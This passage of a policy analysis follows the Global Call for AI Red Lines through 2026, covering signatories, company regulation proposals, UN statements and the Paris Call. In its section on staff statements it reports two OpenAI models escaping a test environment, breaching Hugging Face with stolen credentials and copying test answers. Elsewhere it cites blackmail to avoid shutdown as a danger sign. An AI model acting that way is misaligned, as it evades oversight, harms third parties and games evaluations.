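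The American position changed little afterwards. Kratsios repeated it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). As of June, the State Department still opposed working through international bodies but saw some benefit in coordinating with allies on particular threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

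### How much the range of names was worth

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines launch press release, the organisers claimed an "unprecedented range of signatories" and said it signalled a new phase of concern, in which leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy had joined the AI scientists. The claim about these other fields is largely true, as the launch list included economists, press-freedom and digital-rights campaigners and a former president of the UN General Assembly. "Unprecedented" is harder to assess, because the organisers offered no comparison with earlier letters, and at least one former head of state had already signed the 2023 extinction statement.

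Transformer gave a less favourable assessment, describing the signers as "the usual suspects", such as Hinton and Bengio, plus some new names. It pointed out that many of them had also signed the Beijing statement in 2024. The agreement between Chinese and Western scientists was therefore about eighteen months old, and the organisers had mainly added support from outside AI research.

That support came with a loss of detail, since the scientists in Beijing had agreed on five specific red lines and the much larger group in 2025 endorsed none in particular. Gizmodo mocked the result as an appeal for "the broadest of guardrails" and complained that the signatories had left the hard part to governments with competing motives. The only firm content it found was the organisers' outline of a treaty, which appears in the FAQ rather than the letter and has a list of prohibitions, a means of verification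 and an independent overseer.

The organisers do not really dispute that the agreement is thin. They describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They also want specialists in each field to draft proposals. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of a March 2026 report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has begun to list the ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. Segerie invited critics to send in better ideas.

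This is a reasonable defence of the letter as a first step. Two hundred people with different expertise could not have negotiated a treaty by email, and a historian or an economist has no special competence to say when an AI system has become too good at hacking. But it also means that we can't infer much from the length of the list about how hard the negotiations would be. The organisers present a ban on mass surveillance, for example, as a principle that all 193 members of UNESCO have already adopted, but the recommendation that contains it is not binding. Gizmodo mentioned reports that some American intelligence officials were annoyed with AI companies for refusing to let them use the companies' tools for domestic surveillance, and wondered whether the United States would accept such a ban.

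Transformer expected the letter to have little effect on policy, mainly because of American opposition, but saw the signatures as evidence that more people were taking the risks seriously. The organisers' best answer is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which they cite as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding rules even when the largest military powers stay out. The comparison seems weak for frontier AI. A country that gives up landmines protects people on its own territory whatever other states do, but most of the leading AI developers are American, and a treaty without the United States would not cover what they do at home, though it could affect what they sell abroad.

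Counting the signatures also overstates how many people reached the same conclusion independently, because some signers were agreeing with the organisers. In a comment on the organisers' LessWrong launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one reader who had just signed said that earlier work by CeSIA had shifted their views on policy and international cooperation. This is not improper, since campaigns are meant to persuade people.

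Even so, the list is good evidence that people in several fields, and scientists in both China and the United States, thought the dangers serious enough to justify international prohibitions. Their signatures don't reliably show what their institutions thought. Senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. Many eminent Americans signed, yet within two days the US government told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI.

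The Chinese signatures may be slightly better evidence of a government's view. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese experts in talks about frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and says that the association's leaders have credibly claimed official support, though the exact relationship is unclear. They would probably not sign a text that their government disliked, so their signatures suggest that Beijing at least tolerated the Global Call, though they do not commit Beijing to anything. In his speech to the Security Council, Ma backed human control and a central role for the UN, but mentioned neither the Global Call nor red lines.

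## What signatories and absentees did next, October 2025 to December 2026

A month after the launch, some of the Global Call's signers backed a much stricter rule. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Mary Robinson and Stephen Fry signed both texts. People with little connection to AI research also signed the statement, including Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Its well-known signers included none of the chief executives missing from the Global Call.

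A reader on LessWrong had wanted the Global Call to include a ban like this. Opponents object that nobody has defined what separates very capable AI from superintelligence, so an inspector could not tell when a company had crossed the line. The signers also left open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Still, at least one former head of state was willing to endorse a specific prohibition, which the Global Call's organisers had thought too risky to include. They may have been right to leave it out of their own letter, since many of the organisations on the launch list might have refused to sign.

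The statement was not binding on its signatories, but some legislators later took up the idea. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar bill in the US Congress. No government has enacted such a ban.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US military

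In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions from a $200 million contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the restrictions covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same restrictions.

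Both restrictions resemble examples of red lines in the organisers' FAQ, although the surveillance restriction is narrower because it covers only domestic use. Unlike anything in the Global Call, they were enforceable, since a customer had to accept them to get the product. But a contract binds only the parties to it. Anthropic could drop the limits later, and the military could buy from another company.

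CeSIA, the group that started the Global Call, praised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although he had not signed it. Its newsletter *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, named after the film *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, casts him as "the Good", a shrewd bounty hunter known for not sacrificing his principles to profit. The tone is joking, but the episode shows that not signing the Call was a poor predictor of what a chief executive would refuse to sell.

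Governments did less that February. The organisers had hoped that states would use the AI summit in New Delhi to endorse some initial red lines, by turning the companies' voluntary promises into shared risk thresholds. More than 80 countries sent official delegations, which agreed on a declaration arranged in seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which was about democratising access to AI resources. CeSIA titled its next newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

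CeSIA then looked to the G7, which France was chairing. In *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, it noted that the French presidency had made an international consensus on AI safety one of its priorities, and said the ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May came at a pivotal moment. But it had doubts about France, which was supporting a change to EU law that would delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by almost two years.

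### Company heads and their staff, summer 2026

Over about five weeks in June and July 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios found that they agreed on much. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. They also wanted the United States to set the terms.

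They disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day. Hassabis preferred a body like FINRA, through which American brokers police themselves under federal supervision. The industry would fund it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling in the market. Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The forum would certify countries as well as companies, and countries that fell short could lose access to frontier models and markets.

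Altman's plan is the closest to the Global Call. The Call's organisers also cite the IAEA as a model, and the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had already suggested making market access depend on an international audit. The main difference is political, because an American-led forum would let Washington judge other countries, and China seems unlikely to submit to that. In Axios' summary, all three men propose ways to assess individual models, but none lists anything that no model may ever do.

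Critics suspected the companies of self-interest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, and a start-up or open-source developer might not. A more immediate motive may have been to get a predictable regulator instead of more improvised decisions. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities.

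Two other absentees from the Global Call showed some interest. Elon Musk publicly praised Hassabis's proposal, and Axios heard that Mark Zuckerberg was writing a memo of his own. The heads of these companies were therefore willing to discuss oversight publicly. That doesn't explain why they hadn't signed in 2025, but it makes a general objection to regulation a less likely reason.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and over 1,200 by the next. The signers worried that AI systems would take over designing their successors, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools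 to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also signed the Global Call, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. The most senior Google DeepMind signer Nolan named was Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment. Neither article lists Altman or Hassabis as a signer. Both put Amodei first, so they would probably have mentioned the other two chief executives if those two had signed.

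The statement attracted far more company staff than the Global Call, which about 50 had signed by the spring of 2026. It also demanded much less. The signers wanted the option of a pause but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted a neutral party to check that every company was complying if a pause took place, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

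The staff's concern overlaps with the Global Call's example of a red line on self-improvement. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. A ban that exempts anything a person has authorised would hardly affect this, so the staff's request for ways to control the speed may be more practical.

The statement also followed a security breach. Nolan reported that two OpenAI models, one of them newly released, had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an internal test environment and reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and copied the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

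### September 2026: calls from the UN and from governments

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in a speech to the Human Rights Council that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted him as asking, "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" He also complained that a "handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology.

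Türk gave a more concrete test than the Global Call does. He considered a system "too powerful" if it escaped its testing environment or blackmailed its developers to avoid being switched off. An investigator could identify these events, unlike a tendency to seek power. The OpenAI models that had escaped a testing environment only weeks earlier would count as too powerful under this test, and one of them was already on the market. However, Türk named no system, and a High Commissioner can only urge states to act.

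A week later, AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026).

No serving leader had signed the Global Call, but on 21 September a group of them issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Finland and Norway led it, and 22 countries and the European Commission backed it, but the United States and China did not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* describes it as an appeal for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, and notes that France had not signed.

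The Global Call's signatories had the same concern about human control, but the September appeal called for stronger oversight rather than prohibitions. A government could support the appeal and still allow every system that the Global Call's organisers would ban, as long as someone was supervising it.

Two days later the UN Security Council held another meeting on AI. Two scientists had briefed it in 2025, and this time the speakers included leaders of three of the world's largest AI companies. They warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves, escape human control and threaten international security, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for worldwide regulation, though a year earlier neither company's chief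 executive had signed a letter asking for much the same thing.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part, many by video. They included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all", but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States had not signed. China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

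The list of signers changed within a day. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft
- Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs
- Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia

The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. It is unclear whether the company withdrew or was omitted by mistake.

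The wording differs too. In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. The Canadian text may be an earlier draft, but the difference matters to anyone who wants rules that outsiders can check.

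The companies promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build fail-safes that let them stop any model operations "within their control", even while a model is in training or only their own staff are using it. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and to work on sharing information about serious incidents.

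The promise about shutdowns comes closest to a red line. One example in the Global Call's FAQ is a ban on developing any system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose control of it. The companies in Paris promised less, because their commitment covers only operations within their control. A developer can switch off its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded or that a model has made on someone else's computers. The ban is mainly meant to prevent that last situation.

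The signatories also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". These are the standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise requires nothing in a country that has none.

CeSIA objected that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc noted that the companies agreed to shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but not to any shared limits on risk. The lack of limits was probably central to CeSIA's complaint, since shared thresholds were one of the Global Call's demands. Under the Paris Call, two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models, publish the finding in the same format and make opposite decisions about release.

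Other people from the Global Call were more willing to support the declaration. Bengio endorsed it for LawZero, his research organisation, and Nicolas Miailhe did so for AI Safety Connect. Miailhe also founded The Future Society, which organised the Global Call with CeSIA, so people close to the campaign disagreed on whether the text was good enough to endorse, though those who endorsed it may also have thought it too weak but better than nothing.

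The two lists have almost no companies in common. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the largest American developers apart from Google and Meta, signed in Paris but did not sign the Global Call. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Global Call but is not on the Paris list, which has no Chinese institutes either. The governments in Paris therefore lacked the Chinese participation that had been one of the Global Call's strengths.

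### The deadline

By early December 2026, no international agreement had set operational red lines with robust enforcement, as the Global Call had demanded. The Paris Call comes closest, because companies signed it alongside governments and it contains specific commitments, but it falls well short of what the Global Call's organisers asked for in their letter and FAQ.

| What the organisers wanted | What the Paris Call contains |
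|---|---|
| A clear list of prohibitions | No prohibitions |
| Shared risk thresholds | A plan for a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
| Verification that outsiders can audit | Independent evaluation, with qualifications, and published results |
| An independent body to oversee a treaty | Oversight by national authorities, and a promise to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
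| Penalties for violations | No penalties |

The term "red line" does not appear in the declaration at all.

The Paris Call resembles in form the joint ministerial statement that the organisers' FAQ described as a more modest goal, though heads of government signed it. But they did not launch treaty negotiations. The next step may come after the deadline, since the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

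The United States did sign a different declaration that month. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported that it joined Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom in trying to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both this declaration and the Paris Call. The American government was evidently willing to sign AI agreements that aimed to protect the technology from rivals.

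### The campaign's account of its influence

The organisers published an account of their progress on the campaign's site before the events of September and November, so they could not have claimed credit for those events in it. They say they had engaged with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. They list six events in five countries, which matches the workshop figures. This is good evidence that they worked hard and reached officials, but not that any government changed its policy as a result.

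They also report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop. They are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" seems too strong, because these gatherings were all part of one campaign, and its FAQ already gave some of the areas as examples. The last two match examples the organisers added after the launch, so the workshops and the campaign may have influenced each other.

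The organisers have better evidence for their claim that heads of leading AI companies have called for international oversight. Altman's proposal fits that description. Amodei and Hassabis wanted American bodies to do most of the oversight, although both hoped these bodies would have influence abroad. There is no sign that any of the three was responding to the Global Call.

The organisers' weakest claim is that political leaders "ranging from" China's premier, Li Qiang, to US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis did call for a treaty on AI, but he died in April 2025, five months before the launch. Support from Vance would be surprising, given the Trump administration's opposition to global governance of AI. The organisers are more careful when they say that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails at a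 summit in 2026, since they do not claim that the two agreed on any.

Türk's speech is probably the best evidence that the campaign's language had spread. He asked for "international red lines" almost exactly a year after the launch, but scientists and diplomats were using the term before 2025, so he could have taken it from elsewhere. The Paris Call, signed by governments and companies, lists the earlier efforts it builds on, including the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, but does not mention the Global Call.
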